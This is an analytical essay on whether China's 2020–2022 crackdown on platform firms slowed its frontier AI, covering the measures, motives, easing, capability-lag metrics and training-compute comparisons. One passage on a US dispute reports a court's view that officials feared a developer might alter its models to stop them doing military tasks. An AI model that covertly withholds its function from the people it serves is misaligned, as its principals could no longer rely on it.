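# Do political crackdowns on technology firms slow national progress in frontier AI?

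## What counts as a political crackdown, and how could one slow frontier AI?

A political crackdown on technology firms is a sudden burst of state action against particular companies or a whole industry. Politics drives it more than settled rules do, and officials have wide discretion over whom to target and how severely. The usual tools include very large fines, blocked stock-market listings, removal from app stores and exit bans, which stop a named person from leaving the country. China ran the best-known campaign between late 2020 and 2022, mainly against platform companies, the internet firms that connect users, sellers or drivers. Several of those firms had also invested heavily in artificial intelligence, and people still argue about whether the campaign set back China's work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

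The timing alone is mixed evidence on whether China's crackdown slowed its progress in frontier AI. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market debut of Ant Group, the payments company tied to Alibaba, at the last minute. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened a security investigation into the ride-hailing firm Didi. When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Beijing was shocked at how far Chinese developers had fallen behind, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). About two years later a little-known Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, a model that the same paper places at the global frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a less favorable assessment, estimating that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Even that gap is smaller than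 one would expect if the government had crippled the industry.

### Crackdowns and other kinds of state pressure

Most of the ways governments influence technology firms are not crackdowns. Routine regulation can be just as burdensome as a crackdown, but companies see the rules in advance and can object to them. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, published draft rules for generative AI that required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars objected in print, companies lobbied, and the final version that July was softer. Foreign sanctions, unlike crackdowns, are imposed by another government. The US export controls of October 2022, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, may harm a Chinese AI lab more than any fine. State direction of an industry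 uses subsidies, targets and procurement. China's 2017 national AI plan led provinces to compete to build research parks and attract talent, but involved very little control.

Some specialists would not call even the Chinese campaign a "crackdown". In an expert forum published by Stanford's DigiChina project (2023), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University preferred "rectification" because robotics, chips and corporate software were almost untouched, officials still valued the platform economy, and the new controls were permanent. He also argued that the campaign was not sudden, since drafting of the main data laws had begun in 2018. His longer article, *The Great Rectification* (Creemers, 2023), identified six policy goals for the campaign, including control of financial risk. *Agility Over Stability*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2021), instead traced the campaign to a system in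 which top leaders hold the power but lack information, so enforcement swings between very lax and very harsh.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Creemers mostly describes why officials acted and Zhang how they acted. The definition of a crackdown concerns how officials act, so a government can have a good reason to regulate lending apps and still carry out a crackdown if it does so by stopping a listing at the last minute. Officials' methods also varied within the campaign. Another contributor to the DigiChina forum, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, observed that the new capital requirements for financial technology firms were clear and followed a stated logic, whereas the CAC fined Didi more than $1 billion and withheld a full explanation on grounds of national security. The Didi case therefore fits the definition much better than the capital rules do.

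A recent American dispute is a borderline case. In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of endangering national security. The company had refused to back down over its concern that the military might use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The government designated it a supply-chain risk to national security, which bars it from certain government work. In August a federal judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority held that officials had reasonably feared the company might alter its models to stop them performing military tasks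 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Like a crackdown, the designation was sudden and singled out one company. Its motive is harder to establish, and the two courts disagreed about it. One saw punishment for criticism, and the other saw a defensible security judgment. Anthropic lost its Defense Department business but could still train models and sell them to everyone else. It could also contest the designation in courts independent of the Pentagon, and Ant Group had no comparable remedy. It seems fairest to treat the designation as a narrow crackdown, or at least an attempted one, and not to expect its effects to resemble those of the Chinese campaign.

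### What a frontier model needs

Building a frontier model takes skilled people, money, compute and permission to release the result. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run their models. State pressure can restrict any of these. It can also push people, money and compute out of shopping apps and games and into AI, which is roughly what Chinese officials said they wanted.

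People are the most mobile of the four. Technology firms often pay senior engineers partly in shares, so a collapse in the share price cuts their pay, and a researcher abroad who watches founders fall from favour may decide against going home. Singer and Sheehan write that after R1's success some DeepSeek employees reportedly handed in their passports, and that officials in Zhejiang province reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting from the firm. Such restrictions hold a team together in the short run but could discourage future recruits from joining. A crackdown can also help a country's AI effort, since an engineer laid off by a shrinking e-commerce company may well end up at an AI lab.

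Fines affect funding less than the expectations they create. Alibaba could afford its $2.8 billion fine, but investors had to price in the chance that any successful Chinese internet company might be next, and the sector lost more than $1 trillion in market value. In Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, Zhang judged that the campaign had badly damaged investor confidence, had few if any good results, and had entrenched the incumbents it was supposed to discipline. But Creemers pointed out in the DigiChina forum that venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the campaign's most intense year. They could both be right if funds were moving from consumer apps toward the "hard" technologies that officials favoured. An adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington wrote in the same forum that Alibaba and Baidu had increased their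 own spending on chip design and AI. This evidence doesn't show how much of the money reached large language models, the kind of system that turned out to matter.

Changes in funding affect a lab's compute after a delay, because the lab has to order chips and find somewhere to run them. A company that expects another fine may postpone the order. A state may also make up part of the shortfall. For example, the same adviser counted a national computing network among the new forms of support that Beijing was developing. A crackdown's effect is harder to see on compute than on any other input, because American export controls also affect compute directly.

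A crackdown can slow frontier AI fastest by withholding permission to release models. A model that regulators hold back earns no revenue and collects no user feedback. In China, providers file their generative AI services with the CAC, which recorded 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Chinese regulators can delay a domestic chatbot, but regulation and censorship also shield it from its main Western competitors.

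A country's standing in frontier AI depends on its best model, which a single lab can produce. A crackdown could therefore drain people and capital from most of the sector and barely affect the national frontier, provided it left one capable, well-funded lab alone. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, not one of the platform companies that regulators were pursuing. But if a country has only one or two labs near the frontier, pressure on a single firm might do more damage than the whole campaign against the platforms did.

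### Capability lag

If crackdowns affect a country's progress in frontier AI, the effect should appear in its capability lag, the number of months by which its best model trails the best model anywhere. Let F(t) be the best score in the world at date t and C(t) the best score in the trailing country. The lag L satisfies F(t − L) = C(t), so it measures how long ago a model somewhere first reached the score that the country's best model has today.

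Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese lab Moonshot on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The first model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 and came out on 5 March, so the lag was a little over four months. This estimate is rough, because Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a 90 per cent confidence interval of 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores are held fixed, the bottom of that range implies a lag of about seven months and the top a lag of less than three.

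The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates capability with a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the model's chance of solving the task to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which puts results on easy and hard tasks on one scale. DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's own suite, which includes tests the public has never seen, but only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. Percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) relayed a Stanford finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart, but converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast the frontier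 is moving.

That speed is the most misleading part of the measure, because a lag can grow even when the follower improves as fast as before. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, both countries are improving at 6 points a year, and the leader then speeds up to 14 points a year. For the first seven months the lag stays the same, because the follower is still reaching scores that the leader passed before it sped up, but the gap in points grows from 3.5 to about 8. The lag then widens by four-sevenths of a month every month. After another year it is nearly 14 months, although the follower has improved at the same rate throughout.

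If a crackdown had begun at the moment of the jump, observers would have been tempted to blame it for the extra seven months. Something similar may have happened in 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, by mid-2020, some months before regulators stopped Ant's listing, so at least part of the American lead predates the campaign.

### What would have happened anyway

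Claiming that the crackdown slowed Chinese AI means comparing what happened with what would have happened in China over the same years without a crackdown, which nobody observed. China before the campaign is an easy substitute but a poor one, because so much else changed.

The zero-COVID policy brought repeated lockdowns until the end of 2022. The economy grew by only 3.1 per cent that year, one of its weakest results in at least four decades. The property sector fell into crisis. The developer Evergrande was in default, and property investment dropped by 10 per cent, which strained the budgets of local governments that had been subsidising AI firms. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4 per cent by the end of the year, and venture funding fell in most of the world, including in countries that had not cracked down on their technology firms.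 The US imposed its chip controls in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT was released. Singer and Sheehan think the controls had a modest early effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia made new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody knew that at the time, and companies and investors may have planned for the worst.

The list also extends past 2022. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, long after the campaign against the platforms had ended and just as DeepSeek was drawing wide praise.

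The campaign's timing was not random, which makes its effect harder to measure. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. If they are right, crackdowns tend to start near a peak in performance and end near a trough, so performance would look worse after a crackdown began and better after it ended even if the crackdown had no effect.

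Researchers try to address such problems with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If investment falls by 40 per cent in targeted firms and by 25 per cent in similar untargeted firms, the estimated effect is the 15-percentage-point difference, and shocks that affect both groups equally cancel out. In the DigiChina forum, an analyst at Rhodium Group, a research firm, reported that growth in new hiring at leading Chinese platforms was down 50 per cent year on year in December 2021, while technology companies elsewhere were hiring rapidly. That contrast is hard to explain by a global slump. By late 2022, firms around the world were cutting jobs too, which made the comparison much less informative.

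The method also assumes that the campaign did not affect the comparison group. If capital and engineers moved from e-commerce into AI, part of the AI firms' gain came from the platforms, and subtracting one group's change from the other's counts that transfer twice. The estimate may be a fair measure of how much the targeted firms lost relative to the others, but it would overstate the country's loss, and for frontier AI it could even show a loss where there was a gain.

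## What did Beijing do to its technology firms from 2020 to 2022, and why did it stop?

Beijing's campaign against technology firms was a series of separate actions by several agencies. It began with a payments company in November 2020, and by summer 2021 it had spread to online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing, private tutoring and video games.

### The measures

The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant Group's listing on 3 November 2020, two days before a $35 billion share offering in Shanghai and Hong Kong that would have been the world's largest. The exchange's brief *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites two reasons: regulators had summoned the company's controller, chairman and chief executive for an interview, and the regulatory environment for financial technology had changed. *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group*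 (Chen and Frost, 2020) reported that officials had just warned Ant to expect tighter capital limits. Jack Ma, the founder of both Ant and Alibaba, had harshly criticised regulators shortly before the suspension, and he then largely disappeared from public view.

On 24 December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, opened an investigation into Alibaba. On 7 February 2021 the government issued its Platform Guidelines, its first antitrust guidance for internet platforms. Slaughter and May's *Regulating Digital* explains that the guidelines let officials treat control of data as a sign of market power, and allow for reviews of start-up acquisitions too small to need approval under the ordinary rules.

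On 10 April the regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales, after finding that since 2015 it had forbidden merchants on its sites to open shops on rival platforms. Three days later officials called in 34 internet companies, among them Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, and gave them a month to correct their practices. Meituan was fined 3.4 billion yuan ($530 million) that October for similar conduct in food delivery. The regulator also blocked a merger between two game-streaming companies, Huya and Douyu, that would have strengthened Tencent. Antitrust penalties for 2021 came to 23.6 billion yuan across 175 cases, according to the antitrust bureau's annual report (国家反垄断局, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*). Alibaba and Meituan together account for 92 per cent of that sum.

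Didi listed in New York at the end of June 2021. On 2 July the CAC opened a security review of the company, and it soon told app stores to remove Didi's app. It then moved against Full Truck Alliance and Kanzhun, two other companies that had recently listed in New York. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. Didi could not sign up new users until January 2023.

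Later in July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Shares in New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, fell more than 47 per cent in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the announcement (Li 2022). Regulators also stopped licensing new video games for nine months, until April 2022, and limited how long under-18s could play online. State entities took board seats at some technology companies. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar generated media, took effect in January 2023.

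Only the last two sets of rules regulated AI directly. The recommendation rules required companies to explain their algorithms, give users control over personalisation and spread "positive energy". Singer and Sheehan found that these rules led platforms to add a switch for turning recommendations off, but that many other provisions were too vague to enforce. The deep-synthesis rules required labels on generated content and real-name registration. Neither set of rules restricted the training of large models, although the algorithm registration system that came with them later became a template for the CAC's generative AI rules.

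Two other measures were marginally related to AI. The Platform Guidelines warned that companies might use algorithms to collude, and the Didi case limited how much personal data a company could gather. The Ant suspension, the exclusive-dealing fines, the tutoring ban and the games freeze did not concern AI. If they slowed it, they did so by reducing the revenue, share prices and confidence of companies that also paid for AI research.

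### Who lost money

The fines were much smaller than the companies' losses in market value. *As China's tech crackdown widens* (Yu and Vishnoi, 2021) reported that by 7 July 2021, before the tutoring ban, China's technology giants had lost $823 billion in value since their February peaks. The loss passed $1 trillion later that year. Bloomberg's *Why China Tech Isn't Rebounding After Government Crackdown Ended* (2024) put the fall in Alibaba's market value since 2020 at more than $600 billion, over two hundred times its antitrust fine.

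The crackdown did not cause all of this decline, which is measured from a high point in February 2021. After the Hang Seng Tech Index had fallen 31 per cent, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu traded at an average of 22 times their expected earnings, compared with a ten-year average of 26. If their shares had fallen about as far as the index, they would have started at around 32 times earnings, well above that average.

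Event studies offer a cleaner test because they compare a share's movement around a particular date with what the wider market would predict. Zhao, in *Regulating big tech in China*, found that Alibaba's shares fell 8.5 per cent more than expected in the seven days around the opening of its investigation, while its rivals' shares rose. Investigations of American platforms in the United States and Europe had hardly any effect when they opened, which Zhao attributes to slower procedures and less certain outcomes in the West. The rise in rivals' shares suggests that investors at first saw the Alibaba case as ordinary antitrust enforcement, bad for the dominant firm and good for its competitors. But Pinduoduo, one of the rivals that gained, went on to lose nearly 70 per cent of its value in 2021.

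Foreign investors bore much of the loss. Chinese law bars them from owning shares in strategic industries, including technology, so many companies list a shell company, often in the Cayman Islands, with contractual rights to the Chinese business's profits. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu drew the vast majority of their portfolio equity from investors in developed countries through such shells, according to NBER's *Chinese Firms Access Foreign Capital in International Tax Havens* (2023). The Vision Fund, a large technology fund run by Japan's SoftBank, reported a record quarterly loss of $7.3 billion in November 2021. The Japan Times (2021) attributed the loss to falls in holdings including Didi and the South Korean retailer Coupang, which Beijing had not targeted. China's ten richest technology founders together lost $80 billion in 2021, almost a quarter of their wealth, according to Bloomberg's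 *China’s Tech Moguls See $80 Billion of Wealth Evaporate in 2021* (2021).

Mainland investors lost money too, but they accounted for only about a third of trading in Tencent's shares that year. Because foreign funds and billionaires bore so much of the loss, the campaign probably did Beijing less harm at home than one would expect from the headline figures. Share prices also determine how much early backers can expect to get when they sell, so the losses could reduce venture funding.

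### Why Beijing did it

Antitrust is the best-documented motive. Alibaba was fined for a recognisable abuse of dominance, and the European Commission proposed its own platform rules in the same month that the investigation opened. Officials also applied the law outside the internet sector. Of the eleven abuse-of-dominance cases they decided in 2021, seven concerned everyday essentials such as medicines, water and gas. But antitrust can't explain the timing, which seems to have been political. By the regulator's account, Alibaba had been forcing merchants to choose between platforms since 2015, and nobody acted until seven weeks after the Ant suspension. The antitrust bureau also described its work that year as carrying out a decision of the Party leadership to strengthen antitrust and prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital".

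Financial risk is a credible explanation for the action against Ant, and Creemers argued the same of the wider campaign. *Digital industry + Hong Kong's new Chief Executive + Economic downward spiral*, from the research institute MERICS, also traces the start of the crackdown to worries about financial stability. Ma's remarks are a rival explanation, and the timing can't distinguish between the two because the warning on capital and the remarks came so close together.

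Data security fits the Didi case best. All three companies that the CAC moved against that July had just listed in New York, and overseas listings now require a data security review. The CAC also reported specific violations, including that Didi had collected an excessive 107 million pieces of passengers' facial recognition data. But DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the official statement shows that the CAC also punished disobedience, accusing Didi of refusing regulators' clear requirements and feigning compliance. Two of the three laws the CAC cited took effect in September and November 2021, after the review had begun, but the CAC said Didi's violations had continued after they took effect.

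The "common prosperity" campaign, Xi Jinping's drive against inequality, explains other measures. Its influence is clearest in technology leaders' promises to treat workers better and give billions to charity. The tutoring ban also fits the campaign, since officials hoped that cheaper child-rearing would raise the birth rate, as Euromoney's *Editor’s letter* notes. But concern about inequality hardly explains the security review of Didi or the suspension of Ant's listing.

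Political control is the hardest motive to test, because any action against a powerful company asserts control whatever its purpose. The best evidence for it is that punishment followed defiance, after Ma's remarks and after Didi decided to list when officials had reportedly told it to wait. The board seats also suggest this motive, as do the founders' withdrawals. Ma gave up control of Ant, and the founders of ByteDance and Pinduoduo stepped back from active roles. Xi described the aim as a balance between using the positive role of capital and reining in its negative effects, in an article summarised in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *China vows to refine capital regulations* (2022).

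The explanation most relevant to frontier AI is that Beijing wanted to push money and talent out of consumer apps. In *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector*, Hofman (2021) argued that the government preferred "hard tech" such as semiconductors, new materials and aeronautics. The Five-Year Plan released in spring 2021 supports his argument, because it had already listed the platform economy and after-school tutoring among the sectors to regulate or contain. If he was right, the campaign should have helped the technologies that Beijing favoured, presumably including AI.

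Steering the industry towards hard tech was probably not the main purpose, though. Robotics, chips and corporate software did escape almost untouched, as Creemers noted, but nothing in the Alibaba, Meituan or Didi penalties directed those companies towards chips or AI. The Platform Guidelines, issued by the 国务院反垄断委员会 (2021), the State Council's antitrust committee, list supporting platform companies' innovation and international competitiveness among their goals. The preference for hard tech explains why Beijing spared some firms better than why it punished others. Hofman also doubted that the policy would work, because Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, all private, were the country's three biggest spenders on research and development. He thought that capping entrepreneurs' rewards unpredictably might discourage the people Beijing needed.

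### How the campaign ended

Beijing began to ease in spring 2022. On 29 April the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for completing the "rectification" of the platform economy and moving to regular supervision (statement reproduced in CSIS, *中共中央政治局召开会议 (2022年4月)*, 2022). Alibaba's shares rose 15.7 per cent that day and Tencent's 11.1 per cent (Yicai Global, *Alibaba, Tencent, Other Chinese Internet Giants Soar as Gov’t Pledges Support*). On 17 May Vice Premier Liu He, the leadership's senior economic official, voiced support for technology firms listing their shares at home and abroad.

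Beijing's immediate reason for stopping was the economy. It had set a growth target of 5.5 per cent for 2022, and private economists thought it would be hard to reach while COVID-19 lockdowns were disrupting businesses and supply chains, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China signals easing of tech squeeze in bid to lift economy*. Officials had lifted the freeze on game licences in April partly for the same reason.

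Enforcement eased much more slowly than the speeches suggested. On 7 May, eight days after the Politburo meeting, new rules banned minors from sending virtual gifts on livestreams, and Didi had not yet been fined. The last large penalties came on 7 July 2023, when the central bank fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan ($1 billion) and Tencent and its payments arm 3 billion yuan. Within days the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, praised platform companies for their investments. Its examples included Tencent's stake in Enflame, a Shanghai AI chip designer, according to China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing ‘Tech Crackdown’*. The agency also said the ten largest platforms had spent more than 500 billion yuan on research between 2020 and 2022, during the crackdown.

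On 17 February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Xi met a group of private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Caixin's *President Xi Meets With Jack Ma and Other Tycoons* (2025) highlighted the presence of Ma, who had rarely been seen in public since 2020. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also attended. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts called the meeting a "symbolic" end to a campaign that officials had in practice stopped years earlier. The six executives who spoke came from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural group New Hope, the chip company Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Ma and the heads of Tencent and Meituan attended but did not speak. This modestly supports Hofman's reading of what Beijing values.

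### The confidence-and-control cycle

None of the motives explains why so many agencies acted within the same few months, or why they relented together. Singer and Sheehan's theory is meant to explain this timing. They argue that Chinese leaders always want both growth and control. When leaders believe the country's technology is strong and its economy healthy, they expect control to do little harm, so they tighten it. When either looks weak, they expect control to do a lot of harm, so they loosen it. The CAC gains power in the tight periods and the NDRC in the loose ones.

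Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras. In the "Go-Go Era", up to early 2020, leaders thought China was catching up in AI, and they invested heavily and regulated little. In the "Crackdown Era", up to late 2022, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition and China published more AI research than any other country, so leaders felt free to impose controls. The "Catch-Up Era" began after ChatGPT's release and the slump of 2022, which led officials to soften their rules and delay a planned national AI law. The "Crossroads Era" began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025, when confidence in China's technology was high but the economy was still weak.

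The first era fits the theory less well than it seems to. Chinese start-ups took 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11 per cent a year earlier and ahead of the American share of 38 per cent. Leaders could easily have read that as strength, yet they regulated little. Singer and Sheehan reply that officials still saw China as behind and that the technology was too new to have rules. They may be right, but their evidence for what leaders felt is mostly industry achievements and the policies themselves. If loose policy counts as evidence that leaders felt behind, it can't be used to disprove the theory.

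The economic half of the theory does not easily explain the start of the crackdown. Regulators stopped Ant's listing in 2020, when the economy grew by only 2.3 per cent. Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 was partly a rebound, and growth over the two years averaged about 5.3 per cent, below the roughly 6.5 per cent of the Go-Go years. Leaders may have cared more about the rebound than the average, and the high valuations of technology firms may have reassured them. Still, a strong economy does not distinguish the crackdown from the Go-Go years.

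A more serious problem for the theory is that the easing came too early. The Politburo moved to end the platform campaign seven months before ChatGPT was released, so alarm about a gap in AI cannot have prompted it. Lockdowns and a growth target that already looked hard to reach could have, but they support only the economic half of the theory. Alarm over ChatGPT better explains a narrower decision, the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023.

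The most recent era cannot settle whether Singer and Sheehan's account is right. They say its two drivers now point in opposite directions and that Beijing's next moves have become harder to predict, so Xi's reception for entrepreneurs and the later controls on AI labs are both consistent with it. The remaining evidence is one complete cycle of tightening and loosening, which they divided into periods when they already knew how it had turned out. Zhang's account, in which poorly informed leaders let enforcement swing from lax to harsh, predicts much the same swing without any reference to confidence in AI.

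Singer and Sheehan are probably right that leaders crack down when they think the harm will be tolerable. The evidence from 2022 suggests, though, that leaders judge this more by growth and jobs than by the quality of the country's models. If so, a government with a strong economy could keep up the pressure on its technology firms for years while its AI fell further behind.

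## Did Chinese AI models fall further behind?

Chinese language models were far behind American ones when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the gap has narrowed since then. It is harder to establish whether the gap widened during the crackdown, because Epoch AI's index of test results starts only in January 2023 and the other series start later. The best evidence for the crackdown years is what Chinese developers built and how much compute they used.

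### What Chinese labs built during the campaign

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, examined 26 large models that Chinese labs released between 2020 and 2022. They chose the most significant language and multimodal models (which also handle images or video) based on size and training compute. They read the technical papers, interviewed researchers at leading labs and followed the discussion on Chinese social media. For each model they recorded the developers, the test results and, where they could find it, the compute.

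They concluded that the best Chinese models were not far behind the Western state of the art. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, an English comprehension test, in July 2021. NÜWA, an image and video model from Microsoft Research Asia and Peking University, set records on eight tasks that November. But developers trained and tested many of the 26 models only in Chinese, which prevented direct comparison with Western models.

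The other measure was size, counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it was easy to abuse. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. In the summer of 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored institute, announced WuDao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion, and English-language media called it the largest language model ever. Ding and Xiao found that WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models, and that no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

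The earliest of the 26 models is CPM, from BAAI and Tsinghua University, described as China's first large-scale pre-trained model. It dates from 1 December 2020, four weeks after the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing. China therefore has no series of large models from before the campaign, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison impossible.

Eighteen of the models came out in 2021 and only seven in 2022. Ding and Xiao attribute the slowdown in the race to build ever larger models to a 2022 finding by the London lab DeepMind, whose Chinchilla model showed that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. The drop could also be a delayed effect of the crackdown, but their sample is not exhaustive, so a count of models per year is weak evidence either way.

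### Catching up with GPT-3

Compute gives a firmer comparison than parameters. Developers often state it in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second for a whole day, which comes to 10^15 × 86,400, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, compared its Yuan 1.0 model with GPT-3 in these units, and Baidu's researchers gave enough detail about ERNIE 3.0 Titan to do the same:

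- GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020): 3,650 × 8.64 × 10^19 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP
- Yuan 1.0 (Inspur, October 2021): 4,095 × 8.64 × 10^19 = 3.54 × 10^23 FLOP
- ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu, December 2021): 3,634 × 8.64 × 10^19 = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

Yuan 1.0 was the first Chinese model in the sample to match GPT-3's training compute, a little over 16 months after GPT-3. ERNIE 3.0 Titan came within half a per cent of GPT-3's training compute after almost 19 months. The lag looks shorter when measured by parameters. Huawei's PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, passed GPT-3 in size within eleven months, but Huawei stopped training it early, at 796 petaFLOP/s-days, or 22 per cent of GPT-3's compute.

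Ding and Xiao's table disagrees with their text, and the lags above use the figures in the text. The table lists ERNIE 3.0 Titan at 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seventh of the amount in the text. Baidu's researchers estimated that training took 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips. The text's figure then works out at 63 trillion operations a second for each chip, about half of a V100's maximum, while the table's works out at 8.5 trillion, which is implausibly low. The table also lists Yuan 1.0 at 4.10 × 10^23 FLOP, about 16 per cent more than 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days comes to.

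Yuan 1.0's paper is dated sixteen months after a Western lab first worked at that scale. The West was hardly ahead on that date, because no Western lab had yet announced a much larger language model of the same type. The next day, Microsoft and Nvidia presented Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters. DeepMind followed in December 2021 with Gopher (280 billion), and Google in April 2022 with PaLM (540 billion). Epoch AI dates the first version of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, to March 2022, and estimates very roughly that training it took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times as much as Yuan 1.0.

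Ding and Xiao's table gives training compute for only three of the seven Chinese models from 2022, and none of the three used more than Yuan 1.0. If the other four didn't either, the largest Chinese training runs stayed near GPT-3's scale for more than a year while American ones grew several-fold. This is the best evidence that the gap widened during the crackdown. The same period included the worst of the lockdowns, but it mostly preceded the American chip controls of October 2022.

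### Alibaba and the developers that the campaign spared

If the crackdown caused the stall, the companies that regulators targeted should have done worse than those they left alone. Ding and Xiao did not make this comparison, but their table allows a rough one based on a handful of models.

Alibaba paid the campaign's largest fine but still helped develop seven of the 26 models. All seven appeared after regulators began investigating the company in December 2020, and six appeared after the fine. Baidu, which was among the 34 companies that officials called in but was never a main target, helped develop four. Huawei and Inspur, which the campaign largely spared, helped develop one each. BAAI helped develop nine, more than any company.

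Two of those nine were joint projects with Alibaba, so the groups overlap. One of them, BaGuaLu, came out in April 2022 and also involved Zhejiang Lab, which Alibaba had founded with Zhejiang University and the provincial government. Some state bodies were still building AI with Alibaba a year after another had fined it.

The comparison looks different when based on the size of training runs rather than the number of models. Alibaba's largest run in the sample, for a language model called PLUG, used 427 petaFLOP/s-days, 12 per cent of GPT-3's total. Inspur and Baidu both reached GPT-3's scale. Alibaba's M6-10T had ten trillion parameters, but only a small part of the model works on each piece of text, so it could be trained in ten days on 512 chips, with less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's compute. Meituan's only model in the sample was trained in minutes on a single chip, and Tencent has none.

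The developers that matched GPT-3 were ones the campaign had mostly spared, but this is only weak evidence that firms under investigation avoided big, expensive projects. Alibaba had planned to train PLUG for 120 days and cut this to 35. Ding and Xiao attribute the cut to limited compute, and they say the same of Huawei, which regulators were not pursuing. PLUG also appeared only nine days after the fine, so Alibaba had probably settled on the shorter run before it knew the penalty. The gap in size may reflect Alibaba's choice to pursue inexpensive ways of making models large. With one or two big training runs per company, there is too little data to tell whether strategy or fear of regulators explains the gap.

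### The gap that ChatGPT exposed

ChatGPT came as a shock partly because parameter counts had made China look level or ahead. Several Chinese models announced in 2021 were larger than GPT-3, but most had received little training, which few readers of the announcements would have noticed.

OpenAI's product was also unlike anything on offer in China. The company had trained its model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and anyone with access to the service could try it free. When Ding and Xiao applied to use Chinese models in January 2023, they found only four that the public could access. Two of them, Yuan 1.0 and the Tsinghua group's GLM-130B, required applicants to describe their background and intended use.

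OpenAI then released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 times that of Yuan 1.0. The first scores that allow a comparison between American and Chinese models come from the Arena, a website that rates models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. Fortune (2026), using Stanford's data, reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead implies that the stronger model wins about 85 per cent of the votes.

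The Chinese model was ChatGLM-6B, a small model that anyone could download, so the score probably understates what larger Chinese systems could do at the time. Still, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, which is the longest lag in the series.

OpenAI was ahead of everyone, though. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, OpenAI's best model in early 2023 had 1,322 Arena points and Google's had 1,117. That gap implies that users would have preferred OpenAI's answer about three times in four, even though Google had more money and chips than any Chinese lab and had faced no crackdown. On these figures, Google's deficit in points was perhaps two-thirds the size of China's.

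### Measuring the lag since 2023

China's lag has mostly been shorter since 2024, but published estimates for 2026 still range from about two to eight months, partly because they use different tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers only hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

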